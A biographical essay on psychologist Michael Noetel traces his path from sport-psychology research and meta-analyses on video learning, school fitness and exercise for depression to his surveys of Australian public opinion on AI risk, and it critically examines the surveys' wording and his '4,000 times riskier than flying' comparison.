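# Michael Noetel: from sport psychology to surveys of opinion on AI risk

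## Training in sport psychology and evidence synthesis at Australian Catholic University

Michael Noetel is an Australian psychologist who studies the risks of advanced AI and what experts and the public think of them. He is an Associate Professor at the University of Queensland and an affiliate researcher at MIT FutureTech, a research group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Readers may know him from a 2024 review of exercise as a treatment for depression, or from the AI Risk Repository, a public database of AI risks that he and his co-authors developed using review methods from his earlier career.

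Noetel earned a Bachelor of Science with honours at the University of Sydney and then a Master of Applied Psychology (Sport and Exercise) at the University of Queensland. His author profile at The Conversation, a site where academics write for the general public, dates the master's degree to 2011. It also lists work with coaches and players in Australia's professional rugby league and Australian rules football competitions, and with executives in wealth management and financial services.

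After a few years as a professional, he went back to study for a doctorate at Australian Catholic University (ACU). He submitted his thesis, *Mindfulness and Acceptance Approaches to Athletic Performance*, on 7 November 2018, after four years under the psychologists Joseph Ciarrochi and Chris Lonsdale. He thanks them for turning someone who "might reluctantly do research" into someone who loves it. By February 2017 he was giving ACU's School of Exercise Science as his address. Plaudit's *Endorsements by Michael Noetel* lists a lectureship at ACU, then a senior lectureship there, then one at Queensland. He had moved by March 2023, when he put a Queensland address on the manuscript *Running from depression*.

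### Control or accept: the doctoral question

Noetel wanted to know whether people performing under pressure should control their emotions or accept them, a topic he later regretted choosing. His thesis opens with the tennis players Rafael Nadal, who described a constant battle to control his nerves, and Novak Djokovic, who described acknowledging negative thoughts and letting them "slide by". Sport psychologists have mostly taught control, using techniques such as relaxation and positive self-talk to try to change what athletes think and feel. Mindfulness and acceptance training instead tries to change how athletes relate to their thoughts and feelings.

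Two theories suggest that acceptance should work. The first is ironic rebound, in which trying to suppress a thought makes it more prominent. In one experiment, telling golfers not to putt short sometimes drew their gaze to the ground in front of the hole, and they then putted shorter. The second is reinvestment, in which players under pressure start consciously controlling a movement that works better automatically. Golfers putt worse when they think "arms, weight, head" than when they think "smooth".

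To check whether the evidence supported this, Noetel, Ciarrochi and colleagues (2017; journal issue 2019) carried out a systematic review, *Mindfulness and acceptance approaches to sporting performance enhancement*. A systematic review searches for all studies that meet criteria fixed in advance and judges the quality of each. The team screened 5,198 papers and kept 66, covering 3,908 athletes. Only 17 of the 66 were randomised trials, and no study of any design met the standard for low risk of bias set by Cochrane, whose handbook guides most reviewers in medicine. No study clearly described how experimenters were kept from knowing which group the next athlete would join, and none had registered its plan in advance.

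Randomised trials found large gains in mindfulness, performance and flow (absorption in the activity), and lower anxiety, compared with no treatment. But the effects on performance ranged from moderate harm to very large benefit (−0.54 to 1.84 in standardised units, the difference between groups divided by the spread of scores). Among trials that compared mindfulness with another treatment, none significantly favoured mindfulness and one significantly favoured the alternative, a form of mental rehearsal. Noetel and colleagues rated the evidence as low quality and declined to average the results because the trials differed too much in what they taught and measured for an average to be meaningful.

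Noetel then ran the kind of trial he had found missing, a double-blind study that randomised golfers to a brief acceptance exercise or a control condition. He registered putting performance beforehand as the main outcome. The exercise brought few benefits for performance, anxiety or mindfulness. It did improve swing mechanics, but that was one of several outcomes and not the main one, so the result may have been due to chance. A brief exercise is also a weak test of programmes that run for weeks. For the third study, Noetel shortened a mindfulness questionnaire for athletes, who were already filling in too many questionnaires. He used a genetic algorithm, a search procedure that repeatedly keeps and recombines the best candidates.

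He concluded that acceptance training might well have wide benefits, but that it was not clear that it was a good use of an athlete's time. Birrer, Röthlin and Morgan were more favourable in a 2021 mini-review of 19 studies from the previous five years, 15 of them controlled. They concluded that various groups of athletes can benefit in both performance and well-being.

### How to build a systematic review and a meta-analysis

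The next large review began with a class at ACU. Noetel and colleagues had compared three ways of running it, one of which used online video, and the video students did as well as the others in quizzes and exams. Noetel says in Australian Catholic University's *How video can boost student learning* that the finding puzzled them, so they checked whether other studies had found the same. The resulting review, *Video Improves Learning in Higher Education* (2021), by Noetel, Griffith and colleagues, is a useful example of evidence synthesis, the combining of many studies by a stated and repeatable procedure.

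Reviewers first decide which studies count. This review included only randomised trials that tested video with college students and measured learning objectively, so a survey in which students said they liked the videos did not qualify. The team then searched five databases with 27 keywords and found 9,677 unique records, most of them irrelevant, as is normal. After an initial screening, they read 329 papers in full, and 105 met the criteria, with 7,776 students between them. Two people independently screened the full texts, extracted the data and rated each trial for bias, so that one person's mistake or preference would not determine what went into the review.

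At this point a reviewer can stop and describe the studies, as Noetel had done with the athletes. A meta-analysis goes further and averages them. Since one course marks out of 20 and another out of 100, the reviewers first convert each result to a standardised effect size. The version here is Hedges' g:

g = J × (mean of video group − mean of comparison group) / pooled standard deviation

The factor J is slightly below 1 and corrects for the tendency of small samples to exaggerate. The average then gives more weight to more precise trials. In the simplest random-effects model each trial's weight is

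w = 1 / (v + τ²)

where v is the trial's own sampling variance and τ² is the variance of the true effect from one trial to another. The τ² term is there because nobody expects a video on suturing and a video on statistics to help by exactly the same amount. Noetel's team used a multilevel version, which keeps several measurements from one trial from counting as if they were several independent trials.

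They calculated separate averages for two kinds of trial. In "swap" trials, which compared the two media directly, one group got the usual lecture or tutorial and the other got a video instead. The average effect of video was g = 0.28. In the other trials, both groups got the usual teaching and one also got a video. The average effect there was g = 0.80, but that figure combines the effect of video as a medium with the effects of extra material and, probably, extra time, so it isn't evidence for replacing lecturers with video.

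If scores follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.28 puts the average video student ahead of about 61% of the comparison group, and an effect of 0.80 about 79%. In Campus Technology's *Study Finds Use of Video Boosts Learning* (2021), Noetel described the gains as a move from a B to a B+ when video replaced teaching and from a B to an A when video was added to it. The gain was about two points in 100 on knowledge tests and about five for practical skills, according to AACSB's *Videos May Improve Student Learning*.

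The review is most open to criticism because its 105 trials were not representative of all disciplines. *When Video Improves Learning in Higher Education* (Trenholm and Marmolejo-Ramos, 2024) reanalysed the team's public data and found that more than 80% of the studies came from health sciences, about half of them from medicine alone. The effects stayed positive in the reanalysis, but in trials where video replaced other teaching, it no longer improved skills significantly more than knowledge. Replacing other teaching with video also helped less in "hard" disciplines (a median effect of 0.15) than in "soft" ones (0.37). The paper concluded that the results apply only to lower-level learning, such as facts and procedures, and suggested that video would do harm in subjects like pure mathematics.

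They are right about the sample, which supports a narrower claim than the title's reference to higher education in general. The rest of their argument is weaker, because they inferred the level of thinking from the discipline instead of coding what each trial tested. The data also include almost no pure mathematics and so cannot show that video harms mathematicians.

### From a school trial to a network of 218 trials

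Much of Noetel's other work at ACU was on behaviour change, especially getting children to move more. Lonsdale led the largest trial, iPLAY. *Scaling-up an efficacious school-based physical activity intervention* (Lonsdale, Sanders and colleagues, 2016) describes the plan to take a programme that had already worked on a small scale and deliver it through internet-based training for teachers. The trial's entry in the Australian and New Zealand trial registry (ANZCTR) lists six components, including better physical education, movement breaks in class and physically active homework.

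The outcome paper, *Effect of a Scalable School-Based Intervention on Cardiorespiratory Fitness in Children*, appeared in JAMA Pediatrics in 2021 with Noetel as fourth author. It reported a cluster randomised trial, in which the researchers assigned whole schools to one condition or the other because a trained teacher cannot easily treat half a class differently. The trial included 22 of the 137 schools that consented and 1,219 children aged about nine, 1,188 of whom had their fitness measured at the start. The test was a shuttle run, in which children complete 20-metre laps at a rising pace until they can't keep up.

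After 12 months, children in the iPLAY schools had gained 3.32 laps and those in the control schools had gained 2.11, an adjusted difference of 1.20 laps (95% confidence interval 0.17 to 2.24). At 24 months the difference was 2.22 laps (0.89 to 3.55). iPLAY cost 33 Australian dollars per student.

A gain of two laps is small. The iPLAY children started at about 23 laps, according to 2 Minute Medicine's *Internet based training intervention for teachers effective*, so the programme's effect was roughly a tenth of their starting fitness, or about 0.16 standard deviations. It is more encouraging that the gap grew in the second year, because the effects of school programmes often fade. The programme's price is also encouraging.

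Other evidence suggests the result is modest. *Effects of school-based physical activity interventions on physical fitness and psychosocial adaptation*, a meta-analysis from October 2026, gives an average effect of g = 0.36 for fitness across 32 studies. Its prediction interval, the range in which the effect of a new programme would probably fall, runs from −0.21 to 0.93, so a school that adopts such a programme could plausibly see no improvement in fitness. Noetel's University of Queensland profile also lists a 2021 pooled analysis of 20 controlled trials, written with Hartwig, Sanders and others, whose title describes school programmes as "least effective for youth who need them most".

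Exercise for depression posed a harder problem of synthesis. Doctors have many options, and few trials compare any given pair of them. An ordinary meta-analysis handles one comparison at a time. In *Effect of exercise for depression* (2024), published in the BMJ, Noetel, Sanders and colleagues used a network meta-analysis, which handles them together. Suppose some trials compare walking with usual care and others compare an antidepressant with usual care. The shared comparison links them:

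effect of walking against drug = (walking against usual care) − (drug against usual care)

The uncertainties add up, so an indirect comparison is less precise than a direct one of the same size. It also assumes transitivity, meaning that the people in the walking trials resemble those in the drug trials in everything that affects how well treatment works. When both direct and indirect evidence exist, reviewers can check whether they agree.

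The team included 218 trials with 14,170 participants who met clinical thresholds for depression. They used a statistical model to estimate how far symptoms fell in each arm of each trial, then subtracted the fall in the "active controls", such as usual care, a placebo tablet or stretching. The subtraction matters because people in the control arms also improved, by 0.95 standard deviations. In the main estimates below, a negative number means fewer symptoms than under active control. The team took 0.20 as the smallest difference a patient would care about. SSRIs are a common class of antidepressant.

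| Treatment | Participants | Trial arms | Effect, g (95% credible interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dance | 107 | 5 | −0.96 (−1.36 to −0.56) |
| Walking or jogging | 1,210 | 51 | −0.63 (−0.80 to −0.46) |
| Cognitive behavioural therapy | 712 | 20 | −0.55 (−0.75 to −0.37) |
| Yoga | 1,047 | 33 | −0.55 (−0.73 to −0.36) |
| Exercise with an SSRI | 268 | 11 | −0.55 (−0.86 to −0.23) |
| Strength training | 643 | 22 | −0.49 (−0.69 to −0.29) |
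| Mixed aerobic exercise | 1,286 | 51 | −0.43 (−0.61 to −0.25) |
| Tai chi or qigong | 343 | 12 | −0.42 (−0.65 to −0.21) |
| SSRI alone | 432 | 16 | −0.26 (−0.50 to −0.01) |

Noetel and colleagues warn against using these results to rank treatments, such as walking above antidepressants, because they searched for exercise trials and so found only those drug and therapy trials that also had an exercise arm. Dance ranks first, but its estimate is based on only 107 people, and the abstract leaves it out. No trial compared exercise plus an SSRI directly with an active control, so the estimate for that combination is entirely indirect.

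The participants also differed between treatments. The average age was 59 in the tai chi arms and 31 in the dance arms, and severe depression was more common in the SSRI studies than in some others. The overall test for disagreement between direct and indirect evidence gave P = 0.06, just above the conventional 0.05 threshold, which the team read as support for transitivity.

The certainty ratings were low for walking or jogging and very low for every other form of exercise. The main reason was the risk of bias within the trials, only one of which met Cochrane's criteria for low risk. People know whether they are exercising, and someone who expects a run to lift their mood may report that it did. The team also found signs of publication bias, but calculated that significant results would have to be 58 times as likely to be published as other results for the true effect to fall below the threshold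 that matters to patients.

Vigorous exercise seemed to work better than light exercise (−0.74 against −0.58), though the intervals were wide and overlapped. Contrary to what the team expected, programmes that gave patients more choice tended to do worse. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to systematic review and network meta-analysis*, Mark Hamer of University College London said this finding suggested that targeted prescription matters.

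Noetel and colleagues nonetheless concluded that treatment guidelines should include exercise prescriptions and that current guidelines may be too conservative. That is a firm recommendation given evidence rated low and very low. It is easier to defend for exercise than for a new drug, since exercise has well-established physical benefits whatever its effect on mood.

Most letters on the BMJ's response page for the review were favourable. By April 2024, one correspondent had asked why the review had no comparison with an SSRI and cognitive behavioural therapy together, the care a depressed patient would ideally get, and another group had asked for a separate analysis of suicidal thoughts. Noetel's team had not replied there. Later pooled estimates still favour exercise, but the size of its effect remains uncertain. *Comparative effects of exercise modalities on depression, anxiety, and stress*,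 from May 2026, gives an average effect of −1.07 across 21 trials in university students, a different population from the review's. Nearly 88% of the variation between those trials was beyond what chance would produce.

By the time of the depression review, Noetel had spent years assessing other people's trials, and this had changed how he read them. In undated comments on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people who try to use evidence to work out how to do the most good, he writes that he used to think randomised trials were the only way to get definitive causal data. He now thinks some of their biases are almost impossible to remove, and that observational studies with good statistical adjustment can make a very strong case, as they did for the harms of smoking. He later clarified that a randomised trial is still generally much better than even a well-controlled non-randomised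 study, and should change a reader's beliefs more. But results vary so much between trials, even those with a low risk of bias, that he is "now much less easily swayed by any single one".

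## Effective altruism, Alexander Saeri and the move to the University of Queensland

Noetel explained his change of mind about trials on a forum for effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the ways of helping others that do the most good, using evidence and reasoning. The movement emerged around 2010, according to *Effective Altruism and the Human Mind*. Effective altruists compare charities by how much good they do per dollar. They compare causes in a similar way, weighing malaria nets against campaigns for farmed animals or work to prevent human extinction. Many of them think advanced AI could cause extinction.

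In another undated comment there, Noetel called his choice of doctoral topic "one of my deepest regrets". He had chosen the question of control or acceptance because he found it interesting and thought that was what a doctoral student was supposed to do. Looking back, he judged it "practically far from helping the most disadvantaged". He would now start with a bigger problem and work backwards to a question at the frontier of knowledge. He tries to make sure his own students do this, even when a study is fairly theoretical.

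He was replying to someone who worried that universities reward new theories more than solved problems. Noetel conceded that some fields do, but pointed out that systematic reviews are heavily cited because they answer a practical question, "what works?". He also admitted that his own work fell short, because the team behind iPLAY, the school fitness trial, could calculate what each gain in children's fitness cost but couldn't put a dollar value on the gain.

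The regret seems a little harsh. The topic may have been remote from anyone's urgent needs, but he carried out his review of the athlete trials while studying it, and much of his later work depends on the same skill.

In 2021 he applied the rule when he advertised doctoral scholarships at ACU. He took the questions from a list of pressing problems kept by 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation within effective altruism. Students could work on widening people's circle of moral concern, teaching better decision-making at scale, helping policymakers use evidence, or improving the way science is organised. His list did not include AI, and he told applicants who were strongest in AI that the scholarships weren't for them, because ACU was not strong in computer science.

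Noetel also chairs Effective Altruism Australia, which directs more than 7.5 million Australian dollars a year to cost-effective global programmes, according to the University of Queensland's *Associate Professor Michael Noetel*. Stackforce, a third-party profile site, lists him as "Director and Chair" from January 2021 but does not show when he moved from one role to the other. His position is relevant to his later surveys of opinion on AI risk because many in the movement were worried about AI well before he asked the public about it.

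### Ready Research and its founders

Noetel, Alexander Saeri and Peter Slattery founded Ready Research, also known as READI, in 2019. It began as a group of volunteers who applied behaviour science (the study of why people act as they do and how to change their behaviour) to problems that effective altruists care about.

Saeri is a social psychologist who trained at the University of Queensland. The university's list of his works includes a 2010 honours thesis on how social norms, risk and trust affect the way Facebook users protect their privacy. His 2015 doctoral thesis was about outsiders who take collective action in other groups' conflicts. In 2018 he joined BehaviourWorks Australia, a research enterprise at Monash University that advises governments and large organisations. His undated forum profile still lists a fellowship there.

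Slattery was already at BehaviourWorks. According to his LinkedIn page, *Peter Slattery, PhD*, he had completed a doctorate at UNSW in Sydney on how websites encourage volunteering and philanthropy, and had helped set up Effective Altruism Australia. He now leads the AI Risk Repository at MIT FutureTech. Emily Grundy, the fourth regular member of the team, wrote several of its plain-language summaries and guides.

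The group's first large project was a survey of how people were responding to COVID-19, which Slattery started in early 2020. It began within Ready Research and then won funding from the Victorian state government. The survey ran for 21 waves over 15 months and collected more than 50,000 responses, the vast majority of them Australian. Slattery says on LinkedIn that its findings informed state policy decisions. Saeri worked on it too, so two of Noetel's partners had run a large, repeated survey for a government before the group surveyed people about AI.

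### The contact-tracing experiment

Going by the University of Queensland's *Associate Professor Michael Noetel*, the first journal article that Noetel, Saeri, Slattery and Grundy wrote together also arose from the pandemic. An app that records whom people have been near does little good unless many people use it, and *Information Safety Assurances Increase Intentions to Use COVID-19 Contact Tracing Applications* (Bradshaw, Ryan and colleagues, 2021) tested how a government might persuade people to install one.

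The team tested two features of the message at once, its tone and what it said would happen to users' data. Self-determination theory, a theory of motivation, predicts that people take up a behaviour more readily when they feel they have chosen it. Half the participants read a text that explained the reason for the app and stressed that using it was voluntary, while the other half read that a responsible citizen must download it. Some participants also read that the app would encrypt their data, that nobody could use it for other purposes, and that it would be destroyed every 21 days. The rest read that the government would own the data and might keep it long-term and use it for something else.

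This made four combinations, and the researchers assigned participants to them at random. They ran the experiment online with 1,117 Australian adults, then repeated it with 888 Americans. Participants rated how likely they were to download the app, from 0 to 10, before and after reading. Before reading, the average was 3.96 in Australia and 3.66 in the United States. These are the averages afterwards:

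| Tone of message | Data protection | Australia | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free choice | Strong | 4.71 | 4.15 |
| Free choice | Weak | 4.24 | 3.94 |
| Duty | Strong | 4.86 | 4.50 |
| Duty | Weak | 4.55 | 3.97 |

Strong data protection raised people's intention to download the app in both countries, whatever the message's tone. It also made them more willing to recommend the app. Tone made no detectable difference in Australia. In the United States, the message about duty produced higher intentions than the one about choice, the reverse of what the team had predicted. Bradshaw and colleagues treated this result cautiously because it was the only significant effect of tone in six tests.

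Data protection had a real but small effect, between about a fifth and a half of a point on the scale. In both countries it accounted for roughly 1% of the variation that the other factors left unexplained. People's intentions before they read anything mattered far more. According to the paper's abstract, messages alone may not be enough to change those intentions.

The study also had no group that read a neutral message, so the gap could have opened because strong protection reassured people or because the prospect of the government keeping their data alarmed them. A health department that said nothing about data might do better than the "weak" groups did. The study measured only intentions. The Australian government released its own app, COVIDSafe, three days after the researchers finished collecting the Australian data, but they did not track which participants installed it.

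### Reviews of giving, eating and teaching

Noetel brought evidence synthesis to the partnership. From 2019 he and Ready Research applied it to charitable fundraising and to reducing the consumption of animal products. Both projects became meta-reviews, which collect existing systematic reviews instead of individual studies. Grundy posted a plain-language summary of the animal products review in March 2022, and Slattery posted one of the donations review that June, according to the EA Forum's *Ready Research*.

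A meta-review lets a small team cover a large field quickly, but it misses any study that no review has yet included. Saeri acknowledged this limit when another researcher's search found effects on giving that the donations paper had left out. The group later used the same format for the AI Risk Repository.

Two larger reviews, both meta-analyses published in Nature Human Behaviour, addressed questions from Noetel's 2021 scholarship list. Saeri, Grundy and Slattery co-authored both, and Noetel was listed last, the usual position for the senior researcher. In 2025 Ghassani Swaryandini, Jessica Graham and colleagues published *Systematic review and meta-analysis of educational approaches to reduce cognitive biases among students*, which addressed the scholarship question about teaching people to make better decisions. Cognitive biases are predictable errors of judgement, such as sticking with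 a failing plan because of money already spent on it.

Geetanjali Basarkod, Liana Cahill and colleagues followed in 2026 with a review of ethics education, which concluded that teaching improves students' ethical and moral outcomes. Its topic is close to the scholarship question about helping people care for the common good. By the time these reviews came out, most of the group's new work was on AI.

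### The move to Queensland and a course on doing good

Noetel moved from ACU to the University of Queensland in October 2022, according to Stackforce. By mid-December he was preparing a business case for a Queensland online course, which is consistent with that date. He had already worked for ACU in Brisbane, so he did not have to change cities. He became an associate professor in January 2025.

The EA Forum entry on Ready Research once described the group as volunteers, but by December 2022 it described a provider of research, training and communication services. The group now has a consulting team and an academic arm that Noetel leads from Queensland, according to its website. The academic arm presumably moved to Queensland with him. Slattery also spent ten months at the university as a research fellow, developing a course on skills for doing good.

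Noetel posted a plan for such a course, *Seeking feedback on a MOOC draft plan*, on 16 December 2022. (A MOOC is a massive open online course.) He and a collaborator, John Walker, wanted to teach effective altruists' reasoning and leave their conclusions mostly in the background, because Noetel thought the skills were less controversial and useful to more people. He suggested that a medical student might gain a lot from learning to compare cost-effectiveness but balk at hearing that medicine has only a modest direct impact.

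Much of the draft teaches evidence synthesis to beginners. In one exercise, the student runs a government's aid budget and must decide whether to pay for chlorine to clean drinking water. Two academics present randomised trials. One trial, with 2,986 young children, found no effect on diarrhoea. The other, in 144 Kenyan villages, found that deaths among under-fives fell by 63%. The student is supposed to set both aside and find a meta-analysis, which pools 15 trials and predicts that a new programme would cut the odds of a child dying by about 25%.

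The example is a good lesson in not trusting a single study, and it matches what Noetel had said about his own reading. But one trial measured diarrhoea and the other measured deaths, so they don't directly contradict each other, and the student can't use an average for deaths to work out whether chlorine prevents diarrhoea.

According to the same draft, Noetel had a project plan for a course on AI safety, the effort to keep AI systems from causing serious harm. He had not ruled the course out, but at the time he considered it less promising. Some of the experts he consulted were short of time. Others thought the field was still too unsettled for a fixed curriculum and that a course would be worth more once the field had made progress.

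### The first work on AI

His colleagues were already writing about AI. The earliest post on the subject in the EA Forum list for Ready Research is by Slattery and dated 25 November 2022. It was the first of three posts on the AI safety community, which he divided into people working on strategy, governance, technical research and movement building. The second, on 15 December, was about how movement builders could improve the supply of contributors and coordinate their work. In the third, in March 2023, he proposed projects and offered a bounty for feedback.

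Saeri published his first post on AI governance on 1 December 2022, proposing "concrete actions" drawn from behaviour science. He summarised his case on a poster for an AI event at Monash, arguing that advanced AI will bring significant opportunities and risks, that people should try to improve the decisions they make about it, and that behaviour science has methods for doing so. In May and June 2023 he was a visiting researcher at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge, where he was especially interested in working out "WHO needs to do WHAT differently" about catastrophic risks, according to CSER's *Alexander Saeri*. Grundy took a similar approach in January 2023, asking why people who want to work on AI safety don't end up doing so.

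These posts treat AI partly as a problem of human behaviour, which a psychologist can study without knowing how to build a model. This was a change from the 2021 scholarships, when Noetel had sent people with a talent for AI elsewhere. The change was gradual, and the group kept up its other work. In late 2023, Grundy was still publishing beginners' guides to impact surveys and to setting priorities.

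Slattery's first post also came five days before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so the chatbot's sudden fame can't have prompted it. ChatGPT did prompt one of Saeri's later pieces, a March 2023 story in which a language model is a country to explore. Saeri explained that he had been talking to a highly qualified user who dismissed the chatbot because it invented citations. The user had imagined it as a search engine looking up stored records, and Saeri wanted to offer a better picture.

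Noetel's own reasons are harder to establish. In an older version of the University of Queensland's *Associate Professor Michael Noetel*, he writes that his career began with evidence synthesis in health, education and leadership, and that he now uses those skills to understand and reduce the risks of advanced AI. He gives neither a date nor a reason for the change. His comment regretting his doctorate is about helping the most disadvantaged and does not mention AI, so it does not show why he changed focus.

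## The surveys of Australian opinion on AI risk, 2024 and 2025

Noetel, Saeri and their colleagues at the University of Queensland and Ready Research began surveying the public about AI in January 2024 with the Survey Assessing Risks from AI (SARA). It ran online from 18 January to 5 February and reached 1,141 adults living in Australia, drawn from a commercial panel of people who had signed up to answer surveys. The team set quotas so that the sample matched the Australian population by gender, age group and state or territory. The project took three people about two weeks of full-time work.

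The Effective Altruism Infrastructure Fund paid for the survey, and Noetel himself has a role in the effective altruism movement. Both are reasons to look closely at how the team worded the questions, though neither makes the results wrong.

### From a panel to a population

The team used multilevel regression with poststratification to estimate what Australians in general think, because quotas alone don't make a panel representative of the country. The method models the answers of each demographic group and then weights the groups by their share of the population in the census.

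The weighting is the easier half. Suppose a pollster asks 100 people whether they want an AI regulator. Fifty are graduates, and 60% of them say yes. The other fifty are not, and 80% of them say yes. The raw result is 70%. If graduates make up only 30% of adults in the census, the estimate for the population is

0.30 × 60% + 0.70 × 80% = 74%

The SARA team weighted by sex, age, state or territory, and education together, using the 2021 census. That creates so many combinations that some contain one or two participants, or nobody. Suppose only two young Tasmanian men without degrees take part, and both say yes. Nobody should conclude that all such men agree. The multilevel model therefore also uses the answers of other young people, other men, other Tasmanians and other non-graduates. Say these predict 75% agreement, and the model gives the prediction as much weight as eight participants.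 The estimate for the group is then

(2 × 100% + 8 × 75%) / 10 = 80%

With 200 such men in the sample, the prediction would hardly matter. In a real analysis, the model sets the prediction's weight based on how much the groups differ. The method was probably most useful for education, since the team had set no quota for it.

Weighting cannot correct for differences between people who join panels and people who don't. If non-graduates on the panel are keener on technology than other non-graduates, or more anxious about it, the 80% in the first example is wrong, and weighting by the census doesn't fix it. The confidence intervals don't account for that error either.

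### What Australians told the team in 2024

About four in ten respondents supported the development of AI and three in ten opposed it. Four in ten expected AI to do more good than harm, and the same share expected more harm than good.

Respondents agreed far more about what governments should do. Noetel, Saeri and Graham (2024) reported in *80% of Australians think AI risk is a global priority* that 86% wanted a new government body for AI, similar to the one that regulates medicines. Two-thirds would support a six-month pause in development so that regulators could catch up.

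The 80% in the title comes from a question modelled on a 2023 statement that many AI researchers and company leaders signed, published by the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit. The question was whether preventing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. In their article, Noetel and colleagues describe it as a question about "catastrophic risks", which is a broader phrase, since a person could think AI might cause a catastrophe without thinking it might kill everyone.

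The team also listed 14 possible bad outcomes. People worried most about AI acting against human values, and about cyber attacks, autonomous weapons, lost jobs and failures in critical infrastructure. They worried least about surveillance and biased decisions. When they chose three priorities for the Australian government, "preventing dangerous and catastrophic outcomes from AI" came first.

That option was likely to do well because "dangerous" covers anything from a faulty medical device to the end of civilisation, so people with very different fears could all pick it, whereas requiring audits or making companies liable are single policies. The result shows that Australians put safety first, but it is weaker evidence of which dangers they had in mind.

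Other answers are harder to attribute to a broad label. Participants ranked AI third among likely causes of human extinction, behind nuclear war and climate change and ahead of pandemics and asteroids. About one in three thought it at least "moderately likely" that AI would cause extinction within 50 years.

### Did the questions create the concern?

When the team posted the results on the effective altruism forum, even sympathetic readers were surprised. One was puzzled that people who mostly supported AI also wanted to pause and regulate it, and that they ranked large, abstract dangers above familiar ones such as bias. The reader thought the answers looked suspiciously like the views of existential risk specialists, and was mildly worried that the survey had led people to express more concern than they felt.

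That could happen for ordinary reasons. Few people have a settled opinion about human extinction, so many form one while reading the question. Reading a list of 14 possible harms can also make AI seem more threatening. And respondents give up nothing by agreeing that preventing something terrible should be a priority.

The team replied that members of the public had also given high figures in an earlier forecasting tournament, about 5% for AI. According to the reply, most people, including its writer, are bad at judging probabilities between 0.001% and 10%. The team also argued that people can support a technology while wanting strict control of it, just as Australians back both nuclear submarines and a ban on nuclear weapons because they want to be safe.

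In the reply, the team then conceded the main point, that they did not know whether people would have answered differently if the questions had made the trade-offs clearer, for instance by telling them what they would lose under a cautious policy. The team was right to concede this, because a large majority for safety means little until people also have to consider what they would give up for it.

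### Trade-offs in the 2025 survey

The team put such choices into the next survey, SARA 2025, which had 933 participants and appears to be the most recent wave. Noetel (2026) reports in *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think* that 80% would support delaying advanced AI by ten years to cut the risk of catastrophe from 5% to 0.5%. Most would support even a 50-year delay. In another question, half of the participants would not accept even a 1% risk of catastrophe in exchange for AI that would solve climate change and lengthen lives by 20 years. The article doesn't state how many deaths would count as a catastrophe.

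These questions are an improvement, since people had to give something up. They also show how much the answers depend on the trade-off offered. In 2024, two-thirds supported a six-month pause. A year later, 80% supported a ten-year delay. Support for delay may have grown, but the 2025 question also included the premise that waiting would remove 90% of the danger, which nobody can promise. As the article reports it, the question included no benefit that people would miss by waiting. The question about climate change and longer lives did include benefits, and the public split evenly on it.

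If most people can't judge probabilities between 0.001% and 10%, as the team had said, it is also unclear how respondents understood the difference between 5% and 0.5%. They may have understood only that the danger would become much smaller. The question gave them 5% as the starting risk, so their answers show what they would want if that figure were right, not whether they believed it.

In the 2025 survey, only 23% of respondents trusted technology companies to ensure that AI is safe. Given two options, 74% worried that the government would regulate AI too little and 26% that it would regulate too much. Similarly, 72% preferred that the government manage risks and 28% that it drive innovation. The most common reasons for not using AI were concern about privacy (57%) and distrust of the companies that make it (32%).

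Noetel concludes that a lack of trust, not too much regulation, holds back adoption, and that safeguards would help, since nine in ten people said that measures such as safety testing and independent audits would increase their trust. The answers can't support a conclusion this strong. People often can't predict their own behaviour, and Noetel had evidence from the contact-tracing experiment that an assurance can have little effect.

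### Is AI 4,000 times riskier than flying?

The article's best-known claim compares the safety people expect of AI with the risk experts forecast. In the survey, 94% of participants expected AI to be at least as safe as commercial aviation. Noetel puts the risk of dying at one in 30 million per flight, or about 150 deaths a year worldwide. He writes that the risk from AI is at least 4,000 times higher according to expert forecasters and 30,000 times higher according to AI experts. The University of Queensland's *New research reveals a huge AI safety expectation gap* (2026) repeats the figures and cites a technical report of 26 November 2025.

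Neither article shows the calculation, so this is a reconstruction. Multiplying 150 by 4,000 gives 600,000 deaths a year. The article opens with the image of five Boeing Dreamliners crashing every day, which gives about the same number if each carries around 330 people, close to the capacity of the largest model. The figure must be an average of deaths that forecasters think might happen later, since nobody claims that AI kills that many people a year now.

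Noetel says the forecasters put the chance of a catastrophe by 2100 at 2% to 12%. Those numbers match the results of the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022. Its superforecasters, people with excellent records in earlier forecasting contests, gave a median of 2.13%, and its AI experts gave 12%. The tournament defined a catastrophe as the death of at least a tenth of humanity within five years. For extinction from AI, the superforecasters' median was 0.38% and the experts' was 3%.

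The 2% figure alone is not enough to reach 4,000. Two per cent of 800 million deaths, a tenth of the world's population, is 16 million. Spread over 75 years, that is about 213,000 a year, or 1,400 times the toll from aviation. Adding the forecasts of extinction closes the gap:

| Step in the reconstruction | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of extinction × 8 billion deaths | 30.4 million | 240 million |
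| Chance of a lesser catastrophe × 800 million deaths | 14 million | 72 million |
| Expected deaths by 2100 | 44.4 million | 312 million |
| Expected deaths per year, over 75 years | 592,000 | 4.16 million |
| Divided by 150 aviation deaths | about 3,950 | about 27,700 |

The chance of a lesser catastrophe here is the chance of any catastrophe minus the chance of extinction, so that no death counts twice. Without that subtraction, the results are about 4,200 and 29,900, slightly closer to the published numbers. Both versions come close to both published numbers, so the team probably used a similar calculation.

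If so, the arithmetic is correct, but the claim depends heavily on the forecasts of extinction, which account for about two-thirds of the superforecasters' total and three-quarters of the experts'. These forecasts are guesses about an event with no precedent. Someone who thinks AI could kill many people but not everyone would get a multiplier closer to 1,500 from the superforecasters' figures.

The forecasts are also old and disputed. The tournament ended in October 2022, the month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so the participants could not consider anything that happened later. Noetel describes the forecasters as having proven track records, but that is true only of the superforecasters. The organisers recruited the AI experts for their knowledge of the field. AI Impacts' *AI Risk Surveys* expresses concern about the sample because the organisers invited Zach Stein-Perlman as an AI expert,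 although he was not one. It also quotes a press report that puts the experts' median for near-extinction at 3.9%, which would raise their multiplier to about 33,500.

Polls of AI researchers face similar criticism. In 2024, Noetel's team cited a series of them as showing that most researchers saw at least a 5% chance of an extremely bad outcome. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* argued that one of these polls, which had 2,778 respondents, may have been biased towards alarm.

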